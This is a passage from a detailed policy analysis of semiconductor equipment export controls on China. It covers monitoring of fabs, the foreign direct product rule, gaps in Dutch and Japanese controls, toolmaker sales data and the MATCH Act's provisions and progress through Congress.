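Anyone can buy satellite images of a fab without China's permission. Patel and colleagues used them to show that unlisted companies were building next to listed ones. Images can also reveal a new bridge between buildings. But they cannot show a tunnel, which machines are inside a building, or what those machines make.

Toolmakers hold sales records for the machines themselves, and the Select Committee's investigation shows that Congress can obtain them. An analyst could compare a fab's purchases with its declared output. If it bought twice as many immersion scanners as its 28 nm production needed, it might be using multi-patterning or supplying another fab. It might also be stockpiling before the next round of controls, as many Chinese companies have done, so the excess would justify an investigation but would not prove diversion.

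The records are also more useful for identifying companies than buildings. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. That estimate helps in deciding which companies to list, but not in locating any one tool. Patel and colleagues warn that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and later move the tool to any fab. Similarly, laboratories that take finished chips apart can establish that SMIC makes 7 nm chips, but not which building or machine made them.

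### Moving a scanner and moving an etcher

A fab would find it hard to move an immersion scanner secretly. The machine is large, and it must position patterns to within a few nanometres, so moving it would require careful realignment. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's servicing. If he is right, ASML would learn of most moves when the fab asked for help. But he may be too confident, given reports of unofficial upgrades to older ASML scanners in China.

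An etcher is smaller and has no such optics to realign, but it still needs new gas, vacuum and power connections, and the fab must test it before using it in production. Some evidence suggests that Chinese engineers could manage this alone. According to McGuire, SMIC South has continued to operate, add capacity and improve its yields since American companies withdrew their support. Allied companies still helped the fab, though, and keeping a machine running is easier than reinstalling it. Fujian Jinhua fared much worse in 2018, when foreign engineers left while it was still installing its equipment. But SMIC has far more experience than Jinhua had, and a company that has maintained American tools for years probably has staff who can move them.

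Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control a tool's use once it is in the country. This conclusion is too strong for scanners while ASML's engineers still service them, but it is more accurate for etchers and deposition tools.

### Notifications and location tracking

The Select Committee wants toolmakers to sell only to final users, notify BIS of the tools they export to China, and regularly inspect fabs to confirm that the fabs use the tools only for permitted production. It also wants location trackers in suitable tools, so that toolmakers can monitor where the tools are and report their locations to BIS when they suspect a violation.

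Notification would be the easiest of these to introduce, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires it under the exception for listed mature fabs. In December 2024, BIS expected that exception to generate 306 notices before shipment, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year, although only one listed entity then qualified. Extending the system to every mature fab would give BIS a record of which building received each tool. A missing installation report would also alert BIS to a machine left in a warehouse. But BIS would receive thousands more reports a year, and it has already lost track of some of its few hundred checks. The reports also would not reveal that a tool had later been moved unless the toolmaker learned of it.

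Requiring toolmakers to inspect fabs would make better use of people who already enter them. However, each company would be checking on its own customers, and a fab could refuse entry or show only its mature production. The requirement would work best if refusal automatically led to a penalty, such as the loss of spare parts and service.

Trackers would be most useful for detecting moves between distant sites. They would be less reliable for moves between neighbouring buildings, because satellite positioning works poorly indoors and a small error could place a tool in the wrong building. A fab could also block the signal or remove the tracker. A lost signal would alert BIS to a possible problem, but BIS would need a visit to find out what had happened, and China's commerce ministry could delay that visit.

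A stronger design would disable a tool after a move until its maker supplied a new software key. BIS's December 2024 rule already requires a licence for a key if the software or hardware it unlocks would need a licence. Such a lock would stop a fab from quietly moving a new etcher, provided its engineers could not bypass it. It would not cover the many tools already in China unless toolmakers could retrofit them, and SMIC could still send wafers over the bridge to a tool that had not moved.

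## How far do US rules reach tools made in other countries?

US export law can now reach almost any chipmaking tool in the world, because almost every tool contains a chip made with American technology. But BIS waives the licence requirement for most tools shipped from 33 friendly countries, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, where Tokyo Electron is based. Dutch and Japanese law therefore largely determines what those two companies can ship from home, and it is looser than US law on ordinary tools, parts and servicing.

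### How a foreign machine comes under US law

US export law still applies to American goods after they leave the country. A company in Singapore, for example, needs a licence to send an American etcher on to a listed Chinese fab. The law has two main tests for whether it covers goods made abroad.

Under one test, US rules cover a foreign-made machine if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. An audit of ASML's EUV scanner found that such parts made up less than 25%.

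The other test, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), depends on how the goods were made. *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out a dozen versions, each for particular goods, buyers or destinations. The simplest version applies US law to products that a foreign company makes directly with certain American technology or software, even if they have no American parts. A broader version covers whatever a foreign factory makes with essential equipment that is itself a product of American technology. BIS used that version in 2020 to stop foreign fabs from making chips for Huawei, since those fabs relied on American tools.

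Neither form clearly covers an etcher that a foreign company designs and assembles itself. In December 2024 BIS therefore extended the rule to tools that contain something made with such equipment. Suppose a Malaysian company builds an etcher to its own design and without American parts:

1. An American toolmaker uses its own technology to make a deposition tool.
2. A fab in Taiwan uses the deposition tool to make a controller chip.
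3. The Malaysian company puts the chip in its etcher.
4. The etcher now comes under US law if the company knows that it is going to certain buyers or destinations.

The Malaysian company would find it hard to prove that its chip was made without American technology. Based on its study of supply chains, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip has passed through at least one qualifying machine. It tells exporters to treat even a single chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies. It also counts testing and packaging as part of making a chip, so an American testing machine could be enough to trigger the rule. McGuire concludes that a toolmaker could escape the rule only by removing American technology from its entire supply chain, which he considers effectively impossible.

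BIS tightened the content test at the same time. For the shipments that the new rules target, one American chip is enough to bring a foreign-made tool under US rules, however small the chip's share of the tool's value.

### A rule for certain tools and a rule for certain buyers

The December 2024 rule created two versions of the FDPR for chipmaking tools, matching the two kinds of control the United States already applied to its own exports.

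The first version covers foreign-made tools of the types on the US countrywide list. It applies if the exporter knows the tool is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, whoever the buyer is.

The second version covers tools for companies with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. BIS initially gave this designation to 16 Chinese organisations. According to Rhodium Group, they included SMIC subsidiaries, fabs and research centres linked to Huawei, and XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC. This version covers far more types of tool than the first, including node-agnostic tools under codes 3B993 and 3B994, more general equipment under 3B991 and 3B992, and some specially designed parts. It applies when a Footnote 5 company is a party to the deal or when a foreign item will go into equipment that such a company makes or orders.

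The second version covers only goods that match the listed codes, whereas an American supplier needs a licence to send a Footnote 5 company anything. It also doesn't cover tools bound for advanced chipmakers that lack the designation, so it is narrower than McGuire's description of it as covering every tool bound for an advanced fab. CXMT, for example, was not on the Entity List when the rule came out, so only the first version applied to foreign tools it ordered.

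BIS wrote these rules because Chinese fabs were getting around the earlier ones. McGuire says officials had learned that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers were selling to listed fabs that their parent companies could not supply from the United States. Rhodium Group says some of these subsidiaries are in Singapore and Malaysia, and reports concerns that American toolmakers had put non-US persons in charge of them because the restrictions on US persons would not apply to those managers.

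### The exempt countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the 33 exempt countries. They are Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and 29 European countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. BIS said it exempted them because their governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to control important tools themselves.

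The exemption changes little for most of the 33 countries, because they do not make chipmaking tools. Apart from Japan and the Netherlands, Germany matters most. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Rhodium Group reported in December 2024 that the German government had so far resisted matching US controls.

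The exemption depends mainly on where a tool ships from. A Dutch company needs a US licence to send China a tool on the countrywide list from a factory in Malaysia, but not to ship the same tool from the Netherlands. A company with a Chinese parent cannot use this exemption even if it ships from Japan. Other countries can earn an exemption for tools on the countrywide list by adopting equivalent controls.

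South Korea is a close US partner but not one of the 33 countries. Under the Footnote 5 version, exporters there need a US licence only for tools under code 3B993, and only if the South Korean government does not impose an equivalent control.

BIS exempts these shipments from the licence requirement without giving up its claim that US law covers the tools, so it could end the exemption by changing its own regulations. Rhodium Group sees the exemptions as a way to make allies match US controls, since allies know Washington can withdraw the exemptions. The MATCH Act would also pressure allies to tighten their rules. As of October 2026, both versions still exempted shipments from Japan, according to a guide by the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026).

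### The same etcher from three countries

Suppose a Footnote 5 fab in China wants to buy an ordinary etcher, code 3B991, from a supplier in the United States, Malaysia or Japan. The table shows whether each seller needs a US licence for the etcher, for a node-agnostic tool under 3B993, and for a tool on the countrywide list. It follows the rules BIS issued in December 2024, before some amendments and clarifications in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It assumes the foreign-made tools contain too little American content to fall under the 25% test.

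| Shipped from | Seller's headquarters | Ordinary etcher (3B991) | Node-agnostic tool (3B993) | Tool on the countrywide list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Japan | No | No | No, but Japan has similar controls |

Since BIS's change, an American toolmaker can no longer avoid the licence requirement by building the etcher in Malaysia, as the two Malaysian rows show. A Japanese competitor with a factory there can still sell the fab an ordinary etcher without a US licence, but it needs one for the more sensitive tools. It can sell all three tools from a factory in Japan without a US licence.

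The exemption can also help American applicants. As under the end-use rule, BIS may consider a Footnote 5 application case by case if a foreign tool that is not subject to the licence requirement does the same job. The Japanese etcher could be such a tool. But this would not help with every customer, because BIS presumes denial for several SMIC companies.

### Where Dutch and Japanese controls are looser

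McGuire compares in detail the US and allied controls in place in November 2025. The Select Committee broadly agrees with him on tools and servicing.

| What the seller supplies | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on the countrywide list | Licence for all of China | Similar |
| Older immersion scanners | Licence for advanced fabs | Sales barred to certain Chinese companies |
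| Ordinary tools for advanced fabs | Licence for every tool | Licence only for certain advanced tools |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | Licence for US persons | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence for most major Chinese toolmakers | Unrestricted, unless specially designed for a tool controlled countrywide |

McGuire and the committee both want stricter allied controls, so they have reason to emphasise the gaps. They also credit the allies with restricting the most advanced tools. Chinese orders for ASML's newer immersion scanners ended, which is evidence that those restrictions worked.

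Chinese customs data also suggest that allied controls had an effect. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, while the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by about 20%. It attributes most of the difference to Chinese fabs choosing more advanced models. Average prices for several types of advanced tool levelled off during 2024, after the Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Rhodium thinks the restrictions at least partly disrupted this trade, though fabs that had stockpiled machines in 2023 may also have needed fewer in 2024.

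Neither American nor allied policy keeps older immersion scanners, such as the NXT:1980i, out of all Chinese fabs. This gap lets China buy a type of machine that no American company makes.

The allies restrict ordinary tools for advanced fabs less tightly than the United States does. An advanced Chinese fab needs many of these tools, such as basic etchers and cleaning tools. American companies need a licence for each of them, while Tokyo Electron can sell many from Japan without one.

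Looser rules on parts mainly help China's own toolmakers. BIS has put most of the large ones on the Entity List, so they need a licence to buy American components. But McGuire says that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of the major subsystems, and that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing versions. A Chinese company that loses its American supplier can therefore often switch to a Japanese one. McGuire also says that ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on some American parts that no one else makes, which gives Washington another way to influence them.

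### Why servicing is harder to control

The FDPR covers goods, so BIS can use it to restrict a spare part but not an engineer's work. BIS can forbid Americans to service tools at an advanced Chinese fab because it has authority over US persons wherever they work. Rhodium Group points out that BIS has no equivalent rule for foreigners. BIS can make their servicing work harder by blocking foreign-made parts, but most parts from the Netherlands and Japan are exempt.

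Allied companies still send engineers to advanced Chinese fabs to help maintain and upgrade machines the fabs already own. A ban on new sales alone would therefore not stop the fabs from improving production.

ASML applied for US licences involving its repair subsidiaries and two fabs, SwaySure and SiEn. According to the Select Committee, these applications gave BIS little control over repairs, because most of ASML's exports to China do not need BIS approval. ASML could still have repaired the fabs' machines with parts from the Netherlands. The applications suggest that some American parts or services would have been useful, but not that the fabs depended on them.

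According to Rhodium Group, the US already had a central aim in its 2024 talks with the Netherlands and Japan of stopping allied companies from repairing chipmaking tools in China. Washington was counting on Chinese fabs producing far fewer working chips without foreign help. Rhodium expected both governments to tighten their controls soon after the December 2024 rule, but McGuire still found large gaps almost a year later.

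The Netherlands has since drawn closer to Washington on chip policy without accepting wider tool controls. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). His warning implies that ASML could still do substantial business there under the existing rules.

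### Sales to restricted companies

The Select Committee's sales data show how differently American and allied toolmakers treated restricted Chinese companies. The table compares each group's 2024 sales to companies restricted at the time with McGuire's figure for the group's total sales to China. The percentages are approximate upper limits, because McGuire gives each total as "over" a round number.

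| Toolmaker | Sales to companies already restricted | Total sales to China | Restricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | $786 million | Over $20 billion | 4% |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | Over $5.5 billion | 22% |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | Over $11.5 billion | 26% |

Together, ASML and Tokyo Electron sold these companies more than five times as much as the three American toolmakers did. Some of these sales would not have needed a licence even from an American seller, because the committee also counts companies on two lists that do not restrict exports. But most of the restricted companies were on the Entity List or subject to strict end-use controls, so the difference in law probably explains much of the gap.

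The trend since 2022 supports this. American sales to restricted companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, which implies a drop of about $1 billion from roughly $1.8 billion, while ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such companies more than tripled. The United States also restricted more companies during those years, including YMTC in December 2022. Each new listing moved existing customers into the restricted group, which would have raised sales to the group even if no customer had changed its purchases. American sales still fell, so the controls probably had an effect.

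The increase in allied sales is less clear evidence that ASML and Tokyo Electron took over American business. The committee found that restricted companies' share of the two toolmakers' China revenue rose by 50%. If sales to those companies tripled while their share rose by half, total China revenue must have doubled, so much of the increase came from China buying more tools overall. McGuire instead reports that the two toolmakers' total China revenue grew by only 50%, which makes the shift towards restricted customers look larger than it was.

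Tokyo Electron is more likely than ASML to have taken lost American business, because it competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. It sold restricted companies $1.23 billion of tools, more than the estimated $1 billion drop in American sales, so it could have replaced much of what Chinese fabs lost. But the committee does not match individual orders, and some of Tokyo Electron's sales were probably to existing customers. Most of ASML's $2.98 billion in sales could not have replaced American ones, because American companies do not make scanners.

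The difference between American and allied toolmakers almost disappears when the count includes customers that the US government restricted later. In 2024, two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, but only 2% from companies that were already restricted when they bought. For ASML and Tokyo Electron together, the figures were 19% and 9%. Matching allied rules would therefore have closed only part of the gap in the controls in 2024, because the rest came from how long the United States took to list companies.

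### The fall in early 2025

These 2024 figures mostly cover sales before the new FDPR versions took effect, so they cannot show whether those versions worked. The committee's partial data through March and April 2025 show that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell below their 2024 level but remained above their 2022 level. Sales fell even though the United States had just added SwaySure, PST, SiEn and other large customers to the restricted group.

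The committee suggests that the two companies may have paused sales while they adjusted to the new listings, moved some sales to later in the year, or begun a lasting reduction. A few months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since toolmakers' sales can change sharply from one quarter to the next.

A general decline in Chinese orders could also explain part of the fall. China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024 but only 24% in the first quarter of 2025. ASML had already said in 2024 that it expected China to account for a little over 25% of its system sales in 2025. Its sales to restricted companies might therefore have fallen even without new US rules.

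McGuire cites the early 2025 data as a sign that the extraterritorial controls worked. He says that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs, but the passage he cites discusses ASML and Tokyo Electron. Both companies were exempt from the new rules when they shipped from their home countries, so a drop in their sales is weak evidence that the rules worked. The rules could still have affected sales from their factories in countries such as Malaysia. The rules may also have made the companies more cautious, as Rhodium Group had predicted, because selling to a customer with a Footnote 5 designation carries legal and political risks even for an exempt supplier.

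## What would countrywide controls cover?

Proposals for wider countrywide controls range from a ban on one type of scanner to a ban on almost every machine in a modern fab. The MATCH Act is the only one close to passing Congress. It would keep immersion scanners out of every Chinese-owned fab and let officials add other tools to the ban. It would also bar certain Chinese companies from buying almost all foreign equipment.

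### From one type of scanner to nearly every tool

The narrowest plan would end sales of all immersion scanners to China, including the NXT:1980i. A Chinese fab could still buy dry scanners, etchers, deposition tools and inspection tools unless a fab-specific rule applied to it. Those tools would be enough to expand production at the older mature nodes. But a dry scanner cannot print features below about 48 nm in one exposure, so new 28 nm lines would become much harder to equip. China would keep the several hundred immersion scanners it already has.

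In a variation proposed by the American Enterprise Institute, Congress would direct the Commerce Department to set limits on measurable properties of lithography tools, such as wavelength, aperture and overlay. BIS would then presume denial for any scanner past those limits, regardless of which Chinese fab ordered it. Officials would no longer need to prove what an exporter knew about its customer. The proposal gives no figures for the limits, so it is unclear whether any immersion models would be exempt. The institute also predicts that BIS would no longer have to evaluate each application, but this is doubtful because BIS would still have to review applications under a presumption of denial.

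One objection is that China could buy the parts of a controlled scanner through other countries and assemble them at home. The American Enterprise Institute accepts this risk and suggests adding vital components to the controls later. It would control whole machines first because assembling a scanner from parts is far harder than buying one.

McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP would go further and restrict everything under codes 3B993 and 3B994 countrywide. BIS has already described these node-agnostic tools and identified them as chokepoints for China, so it would not need new technical definitions. McGuire says the codes include all DUV scanners, but the resolution limit in the scanner entry appears to exclude dry ones. China could also buy the more general equipment under 3B991 and 3B992, such as basic etchers. Advanced fabs need that equipment too, so Washington would still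 rely on fab-specific rules to keep it from SMIC.

The broadest plan, also from the Select Committee, covers every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. McGuire expects it to halt the growth of China's advanced production and substantially slow its mature production. Foreign suppliers could still sell China tools for smaller wafers, which are mostly used for nodes above 90 nm. For finer nodes, a new Chinese fab would depend on equipment already in the country or on Chinese toolmakers, which held 14% of their home market in 2023. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably reach 90 nm.

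| Countrywide ban on | What an unlisted mature fab could still import |
|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Dry scanners and nearly all other mature-node tools |
| Tools under 3B993 and 3B994 | General equipment under 3B991 and 3B992, and probably dry scanners |
| All 300 mm tools | Tools for smaller wafers |

These sales bans would not disable machines already in China. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work on site. The institute therefore wants the same technical limits to apply to servicing as to sales, whoever owns the scanner. McGuire thinks that without limits on servicing, China may be able to keep its existing 7 nm production going for the foreseeable future.

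### How the MATCH Act would choose tools

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, led the bill in the House. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led it in the Senate. The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was drafted in late March. The Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), followed on 13 April. A week later Baumgartner offered a rewritten House version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the committee used as the basis for its vote.

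All three would require BIS and the State Department to draw up a list of chokepoint tools and review it every year. A tool has to pass two tests to go on the list:

1. The United States must be able to bring the tool under its export law. As under the FDPR, a single chip can be enough, so almost every tool passes.
2. No "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, makes a comparable tool in high volume.

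The second test depends on the meaning of "comparable". The Senate bill compares the Chinese tool with the global market leader's, taking account of cost, speed, reliability and precision. The Chinese tool counts as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be indifferent between the two or prefer the Chinese one. A Chinese etcher could therefore be good enough for most Chinese fabs and still not count as comparable, in which case officials could ban sales of the foreign equivalent.

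Neither test mentions a node or a wafer size. Read literally, they could cover tools that only mature fabs use, and the list could grow until it covered nearly as much as the 300 mm plan. The rewritten House version limits this by directing officials to look for tools that "warrant export controls" on national security grounds. How much the ban covers would therefore depend heavily on the administration in office.

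The two House versions also treat Chinese progress differently. The original compared tools with Chinese ones as of the date the bill became law, so a tool would stay eligible for the ban even if a Chinese company later matched it. The rewritten version has no such date, so officials could drop a tool from the list once China made an equally good one. If they did, the ban would cover fewer tools as Chinese toolmakers caught up.

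Both House versions required officials to control a minimum set of tools. In the original, this set included all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", cobalt deposition equipment, cryogenic etchers (which cut at very low temperatures) and the tools that make vertical connections through a chip. Everything else under 3B993 was also covered unless officials decided to remove it. This was close to the second plan in the table, but without code 3B994.

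The rewritten minimum is much shorter. It keeps the tools under 3B001 and 3B002, the codes for the current countrywide list, and adds only the 3B993 entry for older immersion scanners. The bill removes that entry's overlay limit, so the ban would also cover slightly less accurate scanners. The bill's guaranteed controls are now essentially the existing countrywide ones plus the narrowest plan, a ban on immersion scanners.

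Freifeld reported for Reuters that lawmakers had removed many of the bill's original restrictions, including the one on cryogenic etchers, after the bill upset companies in the United States and abroad. Dropping the etchers may have changed little. Chinese chipmakers already could not legally buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. If that is due to a countrywide control with a presumption of denial, the rewritten bill still covers the etchers, since its minimum list includes every tool under such a control.

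The bill also applies to parts. The rewritten version directs officials to consider light sources, optics, lasers, power generators and the chucks that hold wafers. None of the plans in the table would by itself stop Chinese toolmakers from buying such parts in Japan, although McGuire recommends separate controls to do that.

### A countrywide ban joined to company bans

Officials would list fabs as well as tools. The listed fabs could not receive any item that the United States can bring under its export law, however ordinary. The MATCH Act therefore extends both fab-specific and countrywide controls.

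According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), this list would include all fabs belonging to SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Even their fabs that make only mature chips would face the ban. This would be a large change for CXMT and Hua Hong, because CXMT was not on the Entity List in late 2025 and Hua Hong's mature fabs could buy most tools freely.

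The original House bill defined these companies' fabs to include any fab that one of them had ever owned or controlled, any fab under common ownership with one, and any fab making chips at its direction. It also covered companies with a joint venture or research agreement with one of the five or with a Chinese toolmaker. The bill would have reached sister companies such as SwaySure. It would also have covered businesses that a listed company had sold, which even the suspended affiliates rule would not cover.

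The rewritten bill no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. It covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT indirectly, by citing a 2022 law that limits government purchases of their chips, and only if they were under US end-user or end-use controls on 1 January 2026. SMIC and YMTC clearly were. CXMT's case is less certain because it was not on the Entity List, but the restrictions on US persons already applied to it, and the bill counts end-use controls as well as listings. The bill also covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, whether or not it is named, and the facilities of Chinese toolmakers.

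Hua Hong's Fab 6 would therefore face the full ban if it makes 7 nm chips, while the group's other fabs would face only the ban on listed tools. The same rules would apply to Huawei-linked fabs. If one made only mature chips and BIS had not listed it, it could still buy ordinary etchers but not an immersion scanner.

The table shows how the rewritten version would affect four buyers in China, assuming officials have not added ordinary etchers to the list of chokepoint tools.

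| Buyer | Immersion scanner | Ordinary etcher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Chinese fab making only 28 nm chips | Presumption of denial | No new control |
| SMIC fab making only 28 nm chips | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Hua Hong fab making 7 nm chips | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Existing Samsung fab | No new control | No new control |

Under countrywide controls, officials would no longer have to work out what a Chinese-owned fab makes or who ultimately owns it when the tool is an immersion scanner. They would still have to do so for every tool not on the countrywide list, such as an ordinary etcher, so hidden ownership and false declarations would remain problems for those tools.

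### Servicing

The bill defines servicing to include almost any help with a machine, in person or remotely, such as installation, repair, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. The original House bill and the Senate bill set a policy of denial for this work, both on listed tools anywhere in China and on any equipment at a listed fab. Existing foreign-owned fabs were exempt.

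The rewritten House version requires a licence for the same work, but the clauses that impose the controls set no policy of denial. A later clause makes this less clear. It directs officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause just before it sets a presumption of denial for exports. An administration could read that as an instruction to refuse most servicing, or it could approve servicing case by case.

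BIS has no general rule that lets it license the work of foreign engineers, so the rewritten version suggests using General Prohibition 10, as McGuire had proposed in 2025. This part of the US export regulations forbids anyone to service an item if they know that it is connected with a violation of the regulations. BIS would issue guidance concluding that any Chinese fab with a Footnote 5 designation has probably acquired equipment illegally or will probably make chips in breach of the rules. A Dutch engineer would then need a US licence to repair a scanner there.

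The first conclusion is disputable, because most of the tools in these fabs appear to have arrived legally. The second is easier to defend for a fab that makes advanced chips for Huawei. Neither would justify a licence requirement at an ordinary 28 nm fab, so BIS would need another legal basis to restrict servicing countrywide.

### The deadline for allies

Before restricting any exports, the bill would start a period of negotiation in which the US government tried to persuade other countries that make chokepoint tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. Under the original House bill and the Senate bill, this period lasts 150 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027. The rewritten House version allows 240 days, which would move the deadline to 28 August.

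New controls on American tools are due by the same date, so American companies would not have to give up sales months before their foreign competitors. The rewritten version also bars officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries.

China could use the delay to stockpile. It bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, and at that rate it would buy another 37 in 150 days or 59 in 240. Either would be more than enough for the 7 nm line described earlier, even on the most cautious assumptions. These estimates are probably high, because 2024 was an exceptional year and ASML could not necessarily deliver that many machines at short notice. The bill requires officials to report on what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but only if they ask for more time.

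If a country has not matched US controls by the deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to that country's exports. The simplest way is to end the exemptions from the FDPR versions for chipmaking tools, which the rewritten version mentions. Another is to restrict how foreign companies may use American parts. For example, ASML's scanners rely on light sources from Cymer, a California company, and BIS could forbid their use in machines bound for China.

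Under the rewritten version, BIS would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. If an ally then adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its rules. In both House versions, the whole act would expire after five years.

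### How the three texts differ

| | Original House bill | Rewritten House version | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Licences for listed tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence needed | Policy of denial |
| Companies singled out | SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT | SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong |

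The Senate bill puts more weight on diplomacy, though its deadline is shorter. Before extending US controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security. The House versions require only that the ally has failed to match the controls. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could more easily use the Senate's wording to justify waiting, although it would still have to explain the delay to Congress.

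The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the rewritten version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, after adopting one more amendment from Baumgartner (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)). The Select Committee had recommended passing the MATCH Act in a report the week before (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*), although the bill guarantees much less than the 300 mm ban the Select Committee had proposed six months earlier.

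### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make memory chips in China, and TSMC of Taiwan makes logic chips in Nanjing. All three texts exempt such fabs from the countrywide ban if they already exist when the bill becomes law and a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates them. Ricketts' office describes this as an exception for "U.S.- or allied-controlled" fabs, but it covers owners from any country that is not a country of concern, allied or not.

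The exemption mainly protects the fabs these companies already have. A new Samsung fab in China could not receive an immersion scanner without overcoming the presumption of denial. A new building at an existing Samsung site might not be exempt either, because BIS treats each building as a separate facility under its end-use rule and could read the MATCH Act the same way. A fab would also lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

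In the original House bill, the exemption applied to the countrywide ban and to the rule on advanced fabs, but not to the clause on companies that have research or technology agreements with Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. A South Korean fab helping a Chinese supplier develop an etcher might therefore have lost access to all its foreign equipment. The rewritten version removes that clause.

The other plans make no exception for foreign-owned fabs. McGuire recommends a policy of denial for all 300 mm tools sent to China. As described, his plan would stop Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC from replacing or adding most of their equipment there. The American Enterprise Institute's plan covers only scanners, and its presumption of denial would still let BIS approve sales to these companies.

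Even with the exemption, the three companies would still be subject to existing US rules. Samsung and SK Hynix lost their standing authorisations at the end of 2025, and TSMC lost a similar one for Nanjing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the two South Korean companies had received annual licences for 2026, and TSMC announced one for Nanjing shortly afterwards. Annual licences let Washington tighten the terms each year and make it harder for companies to plan fab upgrades that take several years, whether or not the MATCH Act passes.

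### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-July the Senate's version was due to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks (2026), *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*). The House rejected the rules for debating its own version on 30 June, by 224 votes to 198 (Congressional Research Service (2026), *FY2027 NDAA*). By October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still awaiting a floor vote (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

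On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three chip bills to the final defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already consented. Negotiators had not yet released the text, but Faisal reports that it gives allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill, but requires a licence for servicing instead of banning it, as in the rewritten House version.

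That agreement may not hold. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes before Congress could approve it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). He said the bill may slip to 2027 if lawmakers cannot agree on the changes in time, but he still expects enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

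## Should tool controls also target China's mature chip capacity?

Supporters of countrywide controls often want them both to stop tools sold for mature production from reaching advanced fabs and to slow the growth of China's mature chip industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP combines these goals in one recommendation to control any tool useful for "advanced and foundational chips", and McGuire expects a ban on 300 mm tools to achieve both.

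### Why the second aim needs a wider ban

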